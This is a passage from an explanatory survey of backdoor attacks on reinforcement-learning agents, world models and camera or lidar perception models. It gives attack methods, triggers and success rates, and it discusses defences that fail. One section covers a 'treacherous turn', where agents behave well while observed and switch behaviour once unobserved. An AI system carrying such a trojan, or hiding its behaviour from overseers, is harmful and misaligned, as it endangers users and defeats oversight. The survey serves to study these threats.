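Rathbun and colleagues compared Daze with TrojDRL and SleeperNets on three MuJoCo tasks and two robot tasks of their own. The robot tasks are the junction and "Waiter", in which a Fetch robot, a wheeled base with an arm, carries a ball on a plate to a table. In the MuJoCo tasks, the target action was −1 on every joint, which makes the simulated body fall over or stop moving, and the trigger was an extra number in the observation. All attacks inserted the trigger on 1% of steps. The results are averages over five training runs:

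| Task | Daze success | TrojDRL success | SleeperNets success | Clean return with Daze | Clean return, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher (reaching) | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Junction | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 392.7 | 441.3 |

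On the junction task, SleeperNets had a higher success rate than Daze, but its clean return was 158.6, low enough that a user would probably notice. The return's standard deviation was 137.7, which suggests that some of the five robots learned to cross the junction and others didn't.

The comparison on continuous actions is less impressive than it looks because TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for short lists of actions. Rathbun and colleagues adapted them by tying the reward to the distance from the target, but acknowledge that reward-based attacks may need better adaptations. They left out Q-Incept because it has to pick the best action from a finite list.

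Atari games are a fairer test because they suit all four attacks. With the trigger on 0.3% of steps, Daze succeeded 97.6% of the time on Breakout, 99.3% on Q\*bert, 99.4% on Pacman and 99.9% on Frogger. SleeperNets scored 100% on all four games, Q-Incept 99.2% to 100%, and TrojDRL 88.2% to 98.6%. SleeperNets scored only 55.6% on Q\*bert in the previous section's table, but there its rewards had to stay within the game's normal range. That restriction doesn't apply to Daze, which never changes rewards.

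Clean returns under Daze were close to normal, and on three of the four games they were higher than under any other attack. The returns vary too much between runs to support Rathbun and colleagues' suggestion that occasional random actions may train the agent to recover from mistakes. Two sets of runs on Hopper with the same settings averaged clean returns of 2,321.5 and 1,926.3, a larger gap than most of the differences between attacked and unattacked agents.

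The length of the daze matters more than the number of triggers. On Hopper, with the trigger on 1% of steps, raising the daze length k from 1 to 8 increased the attack's success rate from 40.3% to 92.4%. Doubling the triggers to 2% lowered it to 85.8%, and combining that with k = 16 cut the average clean return to 1,407.7. Total tampering is higher than the poisoning rate, which doesn't count the dazed steps. Those made up at most 0.23% of steps on Atari but 2.3% on the junction task, more than twice the share of steps with a trigger.

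The main experiments used the training algorithm PPO. Against TD3, which estimates each state's value from its estimate for the next state, Daze's success rate on the MuJoCo tasks rose to at least 99.5%. Rathbun and colleagues think this is because TD3 quickly learns that dazed states are bad and attributes their low value to the action that led to them. Against DQN, an older algorithm for games, Daze succeeded on Breakout 74.1% of the time at the 0.3% rate and 90.1% at 1%. These results matter more for judging the threat than a few extra percentage points against PPO would, because a simulator's developer doesn't know which algorithm the user will choose.

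### Do the triggers work on real robots?

A policy trained in simulation may fail on a real robot because of things like noisy sensors or slightly different wheels, and a trojan might be lost for the same reasons. Two papers from early 2026 tested this on hardware.

Rathbun and colleagues put their Daze-trained policies on a Turtlebot2 robot for the junction and on a Fetch robot for the Waiter task. The other robot at the junction was a second Turtlebot2 that ran a fixed policy. To make the transfer as easy as they could, they used real arenas nearly the same size as the simulated ones, with flat walls to keep background objects out of view. The simulator also varied the position, size and depth values of the plus shape during training, so that the policy would recognise a foam copy.

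In the junction test, the robot drove forward and almost never turned when the trigger was in view. One video shows it starting to stop for the other robot, then seeing the trigger, driving on and colliding with the other robot. The Fetch robot normally made small turns in both directions to keep the ball balanced. With the trigger present, it turned left almost all the time, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

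The evidence from these tests consists of videos and plots of the robots' speeds, with the plots for each task based on two runs. The success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% come from the simulator, and Rathbun and colleagues give no equivalent for the real robots. The tests show that the trojan can survive the transfer in a carefully matched room, but they provide little evidence of how often it would. In the abstract of their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Rathbun and colleagues claim that this is the first time a trojan in a reinforcement-learning agent has carried over to real robotic hardware.

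*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* does give success rates on hardware. Its attack, DGBA, uses a printed patch on the floor as the trigger. The target was a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that steers using a colour camera and a lidar (a laser distance sensor). The robot's policy received an 84-by-84-pixel image and 36 distance readings. The patch changes the image, but the attacker can't choose the accompanying lidar readings, which differ each time the robot approaches.

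DGBA tries to cope with this by training on many different patches. The attack alters the 5% of steps with the largest advantage, positive or negative. For each of these steps, a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise, generates a new patch. The training program then varies the patch's brightness, contrast and size, and sometimes covers part of it. It also pushes the policy's speed commands towards one of four targets: stop, drive straight, turn left or turn right. After this training in the Gazebo simulator, the attacker prints one of the patches and lays it on the real robot's route.

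The researchers counted an attack as successful if the robot carried out the target behaviour after seeing the patch, and a clean trial as successful if it reached its goal without a collision:

| Attack | Attack success on the robot | Clean success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| DGBA | 83.5% | 89.1% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 87.3% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 85.6% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 88.7% |
| No attack | – | 91.1% |

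DGBA's success rate was 76.3% against TRPO, another training algorithm. Against PPO, replacing the generated patches with one fixed patch cut the success rate from 83.5% to 43.4%, the largest drop from removing any part of the method. Choosing the altered steps at random cut it to 51.6%, and leaving out the variations in brightness and size cut it to 56.7%.

This is the best evidence so far that a trigger learned in simulation can work reliably on a real machine, but there are reasons to discount it. The table has no attack figure for an untampered robot driving past the same patch. This comparison matters because a normal robot often drives straight, and because the patch generator trains against the policy itself, so the patches may be partly adversarial examples. The paper also describes SleeperNets as a "representation-level" backdoor, although SleeperNets works by changing rewards, which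 raises doubts about how faithful the paper's reproduction is.

The paper's explanation for DGBA's advantage is also less well supported than the advantage itself. The paper argues that a fixed patch fails because the lidar readings around it keep changing. But a fixed patch also appears with many different lidar readings during training, so a policy could learn to ignore the readings. DGBA's varied patches may instead have prepared the policy for the differences between a rendered patch and a photographed one. A test that held the lidar readings constant could distinguish between the two explanations.

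DGBA also needs a more powerful attacker than the one in its threat model, who can only insert triggers into a small fraction of the training data. The method reads the policy's advantage estimates and updates the policy directly towards the target commands, which requires control of the training program. An outsourced trainer would have that control, but a malicious simulator developer wouldn't.

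### Other agents in the environment

Some environments include other agents, such as opponents in a game, traders in a simulated market or drivers on a simulated road. Users also download trained agents to practise against. *Fox in the Henhouse* shows that a supplier of such agents can plant a trojan by choosing their moves, without changing the simulator. The attack is called SCAB.

Daze punishes disobedience, while SCAB rewards obedience by losing on purpose. In the main experiments, the trigger is four consecutive steps in which the supplied opponent does nothing. The target behaviour is a fixed sequence of four moves: in Pong the victim should move down four times, and in the other two games it should do nothing for four steps. During training, the supplied agent switches between four modes:

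1. It plays to win, like any decent opponent.
2. Occasionally it performs the trigger. In the main tests, the probability of this was 3%.
3. It watches the victim's next four moves, using a separate network that works out each move from the change on the screen.
4. If the moves match the target sequence, it plays to lose until the victim has gained a set amount, then goes back to playing to win. If they don't match, it goes back at once.

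The supplied agent never needs to read the victim's reward, which comes from the rules of the game. When one player's gain is the other's loss, the agent can track how much reward it has given the victim by adding up its own losses. To lose efficiently, it needs a policy that can lose on purpose from any position against any opponent, so the attacker trains that policy beforehand against opponents that are trying not to benefit.

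The paper's abstract reports that SCAB activates over 90% of triggered actions and reduces the victim's return by 80%. Both figures describe the best case, in which the victim plays Boxing and has a network with long-term memory. Success rates with the 3% setting varied a lot:

| Game | Victim sees only the last ten frames | Victim also has long-term memory |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 31.4–34.4% | 39.0–48.0% |
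| Boxing | 33.8–35.0% | 86.5–91.3% |
| Surround | 53.4–67.3% | 83.2–84.4% |

The ranges cover two training algorithms. Memory probably helps because the reward for obeying comes some time after the moves that earned it. Pong is the hardest of the three games to attack, perhaps because a player can do well without paying much attention to the opponent.

The 80% loss also requires an attacker that performs the trigger often. In the Boxing case, the victim's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when an opponent spent 30% of its time performing the trigger, but only to 75.1 when it spent 5%. SCAB can also make the victim play worse against normal opponents, which could reveal the attack. In one set of Pong experiments, a victim trained without the attack scored 18.9 against a normal opponent, while victims trained with it scored 15.3 at the 3% setting and 12.2 at 5%. The paper describes the attack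 as stealthy, which seems right for the 1% setting, where the victim scored 18.8 and the attack's success rate was 33.4%.

Further training against honest opponents weakened the trojan only slowly. In Surround, 128,000 extra steps reduced the success rate from 83.2% to 69.5%.

A user could rule out the current version of SCAB by accepting only weights for a standard neural network. The supplied agent has to keep a running total of its rewards and switch between policies, which, according to the paper, is slightly more than an ordinary network can do. An attacker therefore currently has to ship that logic as program code along with the weights.

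### Agents that plan inside a learned model

Some agents have their own simulator, called a *world model*. This is a network that has learned to predict what will happen after each action, and an agent can use it to try out actions before taking them. Training a world model takes a lot of data, so developers have a reason to download one that someone else has trained. In *TrojanWorld* (September 2026), Huang, Liang and colleagues put the trojan in the world model and left the part of the agent that makes decisions unchanged.

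They attacked two kinds of agent. DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer each use a policy that learned from imagined episodes and acts on the world model's summary of the current situation. TD-MPC2 plans at every step. It uses its world model to score many possible sequences of actions, then carries out the first action of a high-scoring sequence.

The attacker first trains a normal agent, then freezes its decision-making part and continues training only the world model. For DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, this second stage changes the model's summary of any scene containing the trigger so that the frozen policy responds with the target action. For TD-MPC2, it raises the scores of plans that begin with the target action above those of the strongest alternatives. Two more training goals keep the agent's decisions unchanged when the trigger is absent and make the target action continue for a while after the trigger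 disappears. Triggered episodes made up 30% of the data in this stage, far more than in Daze, but an attacker who controls the whole training process has no reason to keep the share low.

The trigger was a magenta sphere that appeared in the simulated scene halfway through an episode and stayed for 16% of its length. Huang and colleagues measured control by the typical difference between each component of the agent's action and the target, which was 0.5 throughout. Zero is perfect control. These are the averages for two tasks from a set called DeepMind Control:

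| Agent | No attack, sphere visible | Trojan, sphere visible | Trojan, sphere gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.957 | 0.030 | 0.138 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.952 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.883 | 0.217 | 0.866 |

The two Dreamer agents kept taking roughly the target action after the sphere disappeared, because they carry a memory from step to step. TD-MPC2 plans afresh from a few recent observations, so it soon returned to normal. On one task, TD-MPC2 lost 99.8% of its return when the sphere was visible throughout, compared with about 18% when the sphere appeared only briefly. The attacker has to train most of this persistence into the agent. Without training for persistence, DreamerV3's error after the sphere disappeared rose from 0.008 to 0.799 on one task.

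Control was looser elsewhere. In their stricter analysis, Huang and colleagues count an error of 0.1 or less as success. Only three of the eleven combinations of agent and task set met that standard while the sphere was visible. An attack that misses the standard can still make an agent fail its task. On R2-Dreamer's two RoboDesk tasks, in which a robot arm pushes buttons, the average error was 0.319, but the task success rate fell by 90%. Without the trigger, agents in every combination kept at least 98.8% of their normal performance.

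Each condition covered only ten simulated episodes. Moving the sphere by two centimetres raised the error on one task from 0.31 to between 0.36 and 0.51. The paper counts this as tolerance of small shifts, but it suggests that the attack may work less well when someone places a real object by hand. The trojan was also fitted to one particular decision-making part, which the experiments never replaced, so the trigger might stop working if a user trains a new one on top of the downloaded model.

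Huang and colleagues tried three existing methods for removing trojans on one DreamerV3 task, and none succeeded. The most effective method prunes parts of the network and then retrains it. This greatly weakened the trojan's persistence, but the agent still followed the target almost exactly whenever the sphere was in view.

### Inspecting the simulator's code

Rathbun and colleagues know of no existing defence that applies directly to Daze. Several general-purpose defences use a clean environment to learn what normal observations look like, but a user whose simulator is the source of the attack has no clean environment. As an immediate precaution, they recommend using simulators that are open-source or built in-house, so that someone can examine the code for malicious behaviour.

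The simulator's code is the right place to look for Daze, because it must contain instructions to compare the agent's action with a target and sometimes override it. But Rathbun and colleagues warn that inspection can fail. Robotics developers routinely add noise to images and disturb actions during training, a practice called domain randomisation, because it helps policies cope with the real world. Code that corrupts an image or replaces an action therefore isn't necessarily an attack. It is suspicious when the disturbance depends on what the agent has just done.

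Inspection also has to cover the copy of the simulator that runs. Rathbun and colleagues include cloud-computing providers among the possible attackers, and a provider could run an altered version of a simulator whose published code is clean.

The same dependence on the agent's actions could in principle reveal Daze in the training records. A run of two million steps with the trigger on 1% of them contains about 20,000 triggered steps, which is plenty for a statistical test. But the user doesn't know what the trigger or the target action looks like, and large projects may run thousands of simulations at once. Rathbun and colleagues call for methods that find links between triggers, dazed states and target actions, but they expect that avoiding many false alarms will be hard and leave the work to others.

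None of this helps with a downloaded world model, because its predictions come from millions of learned weights that a reviewer can't read as instructions.

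## Triggers made of events that can occur naturally

Most of the triggers described so far do not occur naturally in the environment. The pixel patch that Kiourti and colleagues used never appears in an Atari game, so an attacker has to insert it into the signal before it reaches the policy. SCAB's trigger doesn't require that access, because it is an opponent standing idle for four steps, which any opponent may do.

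Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, define a *simple* trigger as a pattern in observations that the environment cannot produce, and an *in-distribution* trigger as a pattern in observations that it can. In Breakout, for example, an in-distribution trigger could be a particular combination of the ball's position, speed and direction.

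The definition depends on what the normal environment can produce, which differs slightly from what an attacker can arrange. The plus-shaped piece of foam from the junction experiment is outside Ω because the untampered simulator contains no such object, but anyone can hang one from a ceiling. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, also count stickers on road signs as out-of-distribution, and note that the viewing angle, lighting or type of camera can stop a network from recognising them.

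An in-distribution trigger is easier to present, but the victim may also run into it. If it turns up during testing, the victim will see the agent misbehave, and if it turns up often, the agent's test scores will fall. It may also set off the trojan after deployment without the attacker's involvement, which may or may not matter to the attacker. The attacker therefore wants an event that can happen but rarely does. Ashcraft and Karra suggested that in-distribution triggers would also be harder to detect, because detection methods typically look for anomalies, but they didn't test this.

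The demonstration used a MiniGrid maze in which a line of lava with one gap separates the agent from its goal, and three more lava squares lie elsewhere. If the extra squares join the line to form a cross or a T, an agent that sees the pattern is rewarded only for stepping into it. The attacker changes only the reward. After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the trigger and went to the pattern in 94 of 100 with it.

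### Four environments from the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI evaluation team built on this maze to produce four environments, which are described by Reese and colleagues and by Ashcraft and colleagues. In all four, the attacker controls the training, as an outsourced trainer would, and mixes triggered episodes with normal ones.

LavaWorld has a line of lava with a single gap. The agent sees only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it, encoded as whole numbers from 0 to 10. Reaching the goal at step t of a possible T earns 1 − 0.9t/T, and everything else earns 0. The attacker triggers the trojan by either adding a constant between 20 and 200 to all the numbers or multiplying them by a constant between 10 and 24, wrapping around at 256. This is the only one of the four triggers that the environment could never produce. While the trigger is on, the agent earns a reward for stepping into lava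 and nothing for reaching the goal. The trojaned agents reached the goal in 98% to 99% of normal episodes and entered lava in 98% of triggered ones.

The printed reward formula doesn't match that description. In both accounts, it replaces the normal reward R with 1 − R only where R is above zero, which happens only at the goal. With a limit of 250 steps, an agent that reached the goal at step 50 would earn 0.18 under the formula, and an agent that stepped into lava would earn nothing. The formula is probably a mistake, because the prose in both accounts describes a reward for stepping into lava, and the trained agents did walk into it. As in the Boxing experiment, there is no figure for normally trained agents when the trigger is present, so it is unclear how many of the deaths the trojan caused.

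Randomized LavaWorld places ten lava squares at random and always leaves a safe path to the goal. The trigger is five lava squares in the shape of a cross. Once the agent has seen the cross, it can earn a reward during the rest of the episode only by stepping into one of those five squares. During training, the researchers placed the cross in or near the agent's view, because an agent that never saw it would learn nothing about it. They analysed the trojaned agents that scored at least 90% on both normal and triggered behaviour. On average, these agents reached the goal in 100% of normal episodes and succeeded in 93% of triggered ones.

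Normally trained agents also "succeeded" in 23% to 25% of triggered episodes, even though they avoid lava well. This is likely because the researchers adjusted the scores to account for agents that reach the goal without ever seeing the cross, which is correct behavior. The same adjustment probably raises the trojaned agents' scores a little.

A cross can also form by accident. On an 11-by-11 grid whose outer ring is wall, as is usual in MiniGrid, ten randomly placed lava squares should form a cross in roughly one layout in 2,500. A customer who ran 10,000 test episodes would see at most about four deaths from these crosses, which would hardly change the agent's success rate.

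Colorful Memory tests whether a trojan can depend on something the agent saw earlier. The agent starts in a room that contains either a key or a ball, walks down a corridor, and earns a reward if it chooses the matching object at the far end. It can't see the room and the far end together, so its network needs a memory. Each wall square takes one of six colours at random, and the trigger is a particular arrangement of colours on nine squares at the end of the corridor, three squares in the starting room, or all twelve. When the trigger appears, the agent is rewarded for choosing the object that doesn't match. The agent has to remember that it saw the pattern, because the pattern is out of sight by the time it reaches an object.

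At first, trojaned agents often picked the wrong object when the walls resembled the trigger but didn't match it. The researchers fixed this by adding episodes in which the walls differed from the trigger by only a few squares and the reward was the normal one. They selected 24 trojaned agents with a 100% success rate on both behaviours. Normally trained agents chose the wrong object in only 2% to 5% of triggered episodes.

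Larger patterns are much stealthier because they appear by chance less often. The nine-square trigger appears about once in ten million episodes, but the three-square trigger appears once in 216. In 1,000 test episodes, an agent with the three-square trigger would make about five wrong choices. If it made no others, a careful customer might look for what those five episodes had in common.

The modified Safety Gymnasium is the closest of the four to a real robot. A three-wheeled car drives towards a green target and avoids a red hazard, while teal cubes wander at random. The car's lidar measures the direction and distance of each kind of object. The trigger is a pair of cubes that stay at a fixed distance and fixed angles from the car, for example flanking it or following behind. While the cubes hold these positions, the attacker swaps the rewards for the target and the hazard, and the agent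 learns to drive into the hazard.

The trojaned cars reached the green target in 98% of normal episodes and the red hazard in 98% of triggered ones. Normally trained cars hit the hazard in 3% to 4% of episodes with the same escort, so the trojan causes the behaviour. The researchers included unsuccessful agents in these results, but had filtered them out for the grid tasks.

Two cubes may well flank the car for an instant by chance, but they would hardly ever stay beside it as it moves. Ashcraft and colleagues are unsure whether cubes that did so would count as in-distribution for an agent with a memory. Their car had no memory and reacted to each lidar reading separately, which suggests that a chance alignment would misdirect it only briefly. A larger uncertainty is that real vehicles or pedestrians would not hold the exact formation that the cubes kept in the simulator, which could weaken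 the trigger.

### How hard these trojans are to train

Ashcraft and colleagues measured the difficulty by how often training worked, and not by how long it took. They counted a training run as successful if the agent reached a 95% success rate. The counts below include many more triggers and settings than the results above:

| Environment | Normal agents, normal task | Trojaned agents, normal task | Trojaned agents, triggered task |
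|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 92.2% | 93.1% | 53.8% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 100% | 83.9% | 13.4% |
| Colorful Memory | 50.0% | 86.1% | 67.2% |
| Safety Gymnasium | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that in-distribution triggers can be harder for models to learn. The table supports this only in part. Randomized LavaWorld was by far the hardest, but the Safety Gymnasium trigger is also in-distribution and almost always worked, while the out-of-distribution trigger in LavaWorld failed nearly half the time. How easily a network can pick out the trigger probably matters more. The escorting cubes produce nearly constant values in the same few lidar readings, much as if someone had overwritten them by hand. A cross of lava can appear anywhere in the agent's view, among other lava squares that aren't part of the trigger.

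In the Colorful Memory row, agents with a trojan surprisingly learned the normal task more often than agents without one. Ashcraft and colleagues don't know why, but suggest the extra training needed for the trojan may have helped.

A low success rate is a minor obstacle for an outsourced trainer, who can repeat the training and deliver the attempt that worked. At 13.4%, that would take seven or eight attempts on average. The same rate would be a serious obstacle for someone who tampers with a single training run on a victim's machine.

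### Another player's moves

Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, planted a trojan that an opponent activates by standing still. SCAB's supplier only plays against the victim during training, whereas here the attacker trains the victim and delivers the finished policy. The trigger should be short, so that nobody notices it, but the victim has to keep playing badly after it ends. Wang and colleagues therefore used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and because that memory fades, they wanted the victim to lose quickly. They built the trojan in three steps:

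1. They trained a policy to lose fast by reversing the reward and adding a small penalty for every step that the game continued. Doing nothing would be a slower way to lose, since a motionless player may block its opponent's path. The trained policy lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps.
2. They wrote a program that plays to win until the opponent performs the trigger and then switches to the losing policy. They recorded its games against an opponent that sometimes stood still.
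3. They trained one recurrent network to imitate the recorded play. The recordings don't say whether the trigger is on, so the network has to learn this from what the opponent does.

The last step hides the trojan. A user who inspected the program from the second step would find the switch, but in the network that imitates the program, the switch is spread across the weights. *Plan2Cleanse* follows the same steps to make the trojaned agents for its experiments.

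Wang and colleagues tested the attack in four contests between simulated bodies, with 1,000 games in each condition:

| Contest | Victim wins, no trigger | Victim wins, trigger | Victim loses, no trigger | Victim loses, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoid) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
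| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

The victim's winning rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points. The largest fall is misleading because it comes from the humanoid race, where the trigger mostly turned games into ties and the victim lost less often than before. Wang and colleagues write that the losing rate rose by 4% to 33%, but this is true only of the other three contests. Their baseline games had two normal players and no trigger, so it is unclear how many ties came from the opponent wasting time by standing still. You Shall Not Pass allows no ties, so it is better evidence that the trojan makes the victim lose.

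Without the trigger, the victim won about as often as a normal agent in three of the contests. In Sumo it won 28.1% of games, compared with 35.5% for a normal agent.

Longer triggers worked better. In the four-legged race, the victim still won 40.9% of games when the opponent stood still for five steps, but only 5.0% when it stood still for 100. An attacker therefore has to balance reliability against the risk that an onlooker notices the opponent standing still.

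### Triggers spread over time

*A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which a particular combination of nearby vehicles' speeds and positions made an automated car brake and cause a crash or a traffic jam. Someone who monitored the car's inputs could find that combination in a single observation. Yu and colleagues designed a trigger that no single observation contains.

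The agent assigns incoming computing jobs to ten virtual machines in a data centre. It has no control over which jobs arrive, so the attacker can be an ordinary customer. The trigger is a set of conditions on the differences between four to six successive requests, so each request may look ordinary even though the sequence is unusual. In one version, the second request must be 2.6 to 3 units smaller than the first, the third 90 to 100 units larger than the second, and the fourth 12 to 25 units smaller than the third. A further condition compares the fourth with the first.

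When the sequence is complete, the attacker replaces each reward r, which lies between 0 and 1, with 1 − r for a fixed number of steps, between three and seven in the main tests. The agent learns to assign jobs badly for about that long and then return to normal. The short attack makes the slowdown harder to trace but limits the damage from each trigger. The network's memory is also limited, so Yu and colleagues kept both the trigger and the attack to ten steps or fewer.

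The reported attack success rate is 97.5%, and the trojaned agent kept 97.8% of its normal performance without the trigger. An attack counted as successful if performance dropped by any amount after the trigger, so this rate can't be compared with those for attacks that force a particular action.

### One trojaned member of a team

In tasks that need several agents to cooperate, one trojaned agent may be enough to make the team fail. Ashcraft and Karra tried a small example in Pursuit, a game in which a team has to surround a fleeing target. They retrained one of four pursuers with a reward for coming within one step of completing the circle and a penalty for completing it. The agent learned to reach that point and hold back. Because a nearly complete circle is part of ordinary play, this agent would also sabotage normal games, so testing should expose it.

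*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a much rarer trigger. Each agent controls one unit of an army in the strategy game StarCraft. An enemy player activates the trojan by moving a unit through a set sequence of positions around the trojaned agent's unit over four or five steps. For the next 20 or 40 steps, the trojaned agent tries to make its teammates fail.

Reversing its reward might only make it play badly itself, so Fang and colleagues rewarded it for its effect on the others:

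$$r = (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{failure}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{deviation}}$$

The first term is higher when the teammates' next observations are closer to a "failure observation", which the attacker takes from the worst moment in a set of recorded games. The second term counts how many teammates change their next action because of what the trojaned agent did. To measure this, the attacker runs one step with the agent's honest action, rewinds the simulator, and repeats the step with the harmful action. Fang and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight and did not change the teammates' policies.

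On a map with eight units per team, and with one common training algorithm, a team with no trojaned member won 95.6% of games. A team with one trojaned member won 93.7% without the trigger and 3.1% with it. Across three maps and three algorithms, teams with a trojaned member won between 0% and 18.4% of games when the trigger was present. In the recorded battles, the trojaned unit left the fight but stayed in view, and some teammates moved to bad positions in response, so the rest of the team faced the enemy with fewer units.

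The attack succeeded in every triggered game against two of the algorithms on the smallest map, but a team there has only three units, so losing one could decide the battle even if the trojaned agent had no influence on its teammates. The eight-unit result is stronger evidence that the trojaned agent misleads its team. The attacker has to position the enemy unit precisely, in some cases to within 0.02 of the game's distance units, which may be difficult for a human player.

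Reese and colleagues also raise the possibility that several trojaned agents could divide the harmful behaviour among themselves or help each other conceal it. They expect this to be much harder to spot than a trojan in a single agent, but the TrojAI team explored multi-agent trojans only briefly and had few positive results beyond Pursuit.

### Agents that might learn to hide by themselves

Hidden behaviour could conceivably also arise without an attacker. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while people can still switch it off and pursues a different goal once they can't. The TrojAI team tried to produce a simple version of this without planting it. They trained agents in small environments where a signal or another agent represented the observer, and where the rewards favoured behaving well under observation and then changing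 behaviour afterwards.

Reese and colleagues report that no agent learned to do this from ordinary reinforcement learning, but they could easily implant similar behaviour by poisoning the training or having the agent imitate examples. An implanted version is in effect a trojan whose trigger, the observer's absence, can occur naturally.

The negative result is weak evidence about AI systems in general. An agent that learns by trial and error has to find a strategy by chance before the reward can reinforce it, and a long stretch of good behaviour followed by a well-timed switch is hard to find that way. With poisoning and imitation, the attacker supplies the strategy, so the agent doesn't have to find it. A system that can plan ahead might not need to find it by chance either, but these experiments couldn't test that with their small agents.

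## Trojans in camera and lidar perception models

The agents described so far turn observations into actions themselves, so a trojan can change their actions directly. In many other vehicles and robots, a perception model labels and locates things in the camera or lidar data, and separate software decides how to respond. A trojan in the perception model can send the vehicle off course indirectly, by changing the output that the other software relies on.

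### From a false lane line to the steering

Traditional self-driving systems such as Autoware and Apollo have separate modules for perception, planning and control (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Safety2Drive*). The perception module reduces each image to a short description, typically with lane lines as rows of points and other road users as boxes. The planner receives this description but usually not the image, so it treats a false lane line as a real one.

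Suppose a trojan shifts every lane line 60 pixels to the right, as in one of the attacks below. If the camera has a focal length of f pixels, a sideways shift of Δu pixels at distance Z corresponds to an error on the road of

$$\Delta x = \frac{Z \, \Delta u}{f}$$

With f = 1,400, the lane appears 0.43 metres too far right at 10 metres ahead, 0.86 metres at 20 and 1.7 metres at 40. This makes the road appear to veer right by about 2.5 degrees in the planner's input.

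The planner and the controller both work correctly. The planner draws a path midway between the false lines, and a simple controller steers towards the point on that path 20 metres ahead. The car turns right and straightens out only when it is about 0.86 metres right of the true centre. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so its right-hand wheels end up on the line. At 72 km/h, the car drifts about half of the 0.86 metres in the first second, so the trigger has to stay in view for around two seconds to have its full effect.

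If a trojan deletes the bounding box around a stopped car, the planner has no obstacle to brake for. If it shrinks the box, the back of the car may seem further away than it is, and the planner may brake too late. Real vehicles can catch some of these errors by checking lanes against a map, tracking objects over several frames or comparing two sensors.

### Putting a trigger into the training images

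Perception models learn from labelled examples, so the attacker alters images and labels instead of rewards. The simplest method is to paste a patch onto the image, as in BadNets. The TrojAI evaluation team automated this to produce many trojaned models for testing detectors. As Reese and colleagues describe, the early datasets combined street scenes from CityScapes with traffic signs and triggers, which were coloured polygons placed either on the sign or in the background. A typical trigger made the model mistake one type of sign for another. A model could contain up to four triggers, and two of them could make it mistake the same sign for two different ones.

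A network trained this way might learn to associate a red polygon with a particular label, whatever sign it appears on. To prevent this, the team also put the polygon on other signs and kept their correct labels, much as it did with the near-miss patterns in Colorful Memory. The resulting trigger affects only one type of sign. The team also made triggers that work only in a certain position, such as the bottom left of the sign, or only in a certain colour.

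Other triggers change the whole image, for example by giving it a sepia tone. They are useful for testing detection methods, many of which look for a compact patch. They would be awkward to use against a working car, since the attacker would have to tint the light that reaches the camera.

Object detectors draw a labelled box around each object they find, so a Trojan can do more kinds of damage. The team's triggers could delete a box, add a false one, move one or change its label. Some triggers affected only the object carrying them. In one example, the detector missed a zebra with a patch on it but found all the others in the picture. Other triggers sat in the background and affected every object of a given class. One real-world image showed a trigger on a roundabout, where passers-by might mistake it for public art.

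Pasted polygons still look artificial to anyone who inspects the dataset. Attackers can now use a generative model to add an ordinary object to a photograph, with roughly the right perspective and shadows. This saves them from photographing the object in thousands of places, but the attack works only if the trained model also responds to the real object.

### From edited images to real objects

Early evidence that physical objects can act as triggers came from face recognition. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, most of which showed the volunteer wearing one of seven everyday objects. They trained models to identify anyone wearing the chosen object as one particular person. When a quarter of the training images were poisoned, six of the objects caused this misidentification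 at least 98% of the time on a common type of network. The seventh, a pair of clip-on earrings, did so only 69% of the time.

The earrings failed because of their position. Editing the images to move the earrings onto the face raised their success rate to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face cut their rate from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana off the face cut its rate from 98% to 72%. Face-recognition networks rely mostly on the face, so they have trouble learning a trigger outside it.

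Wenger and colleagues also trained models on faces with sunglasses or bandanas pasted in digitally. The real objects activated these trojans about as well as the pasted ones did. But this is an easy test, because a face fills most of a portrait. A car's perception model has to recognise a trigger from far away, in changing light, while the trigger grows in the image as the car approaches.

Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, used edited images to attack a vision-language model that gives driving advice based on street images. An image-editing model added an object to each of 3,000 street images, following instructions such as "Add a traffic cone in the street". A language model then rewrote the normal advice to recommend sudden braking or sudden acceleration.

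The researchers paired every edited image with the original image and its original advice. Without the originals, the model recommended the dangerous action for at least 96% of ordinary images, which would have exposed the trojan at once.

The model trojaned to advise acceleration when it saw a balloon gave that dangerous advice for 89.5% of test images with a balloon edited in and 1.1% of unedited ones. The rate was 92% on 100 real photographs of people holding balloons, so the attack was no less effective with real objects. One possible reason is that the model's image encoder had already learned from huge numbers of photographs and was frozen during the attack, so it may have represented edited and real balloons similarly. However, the 92% is only loosely comparable with the 1.1%, which comes from ordinary street images. Photographs of the same people without balloons would have been a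 better control.

### Mud and cones that move the lane

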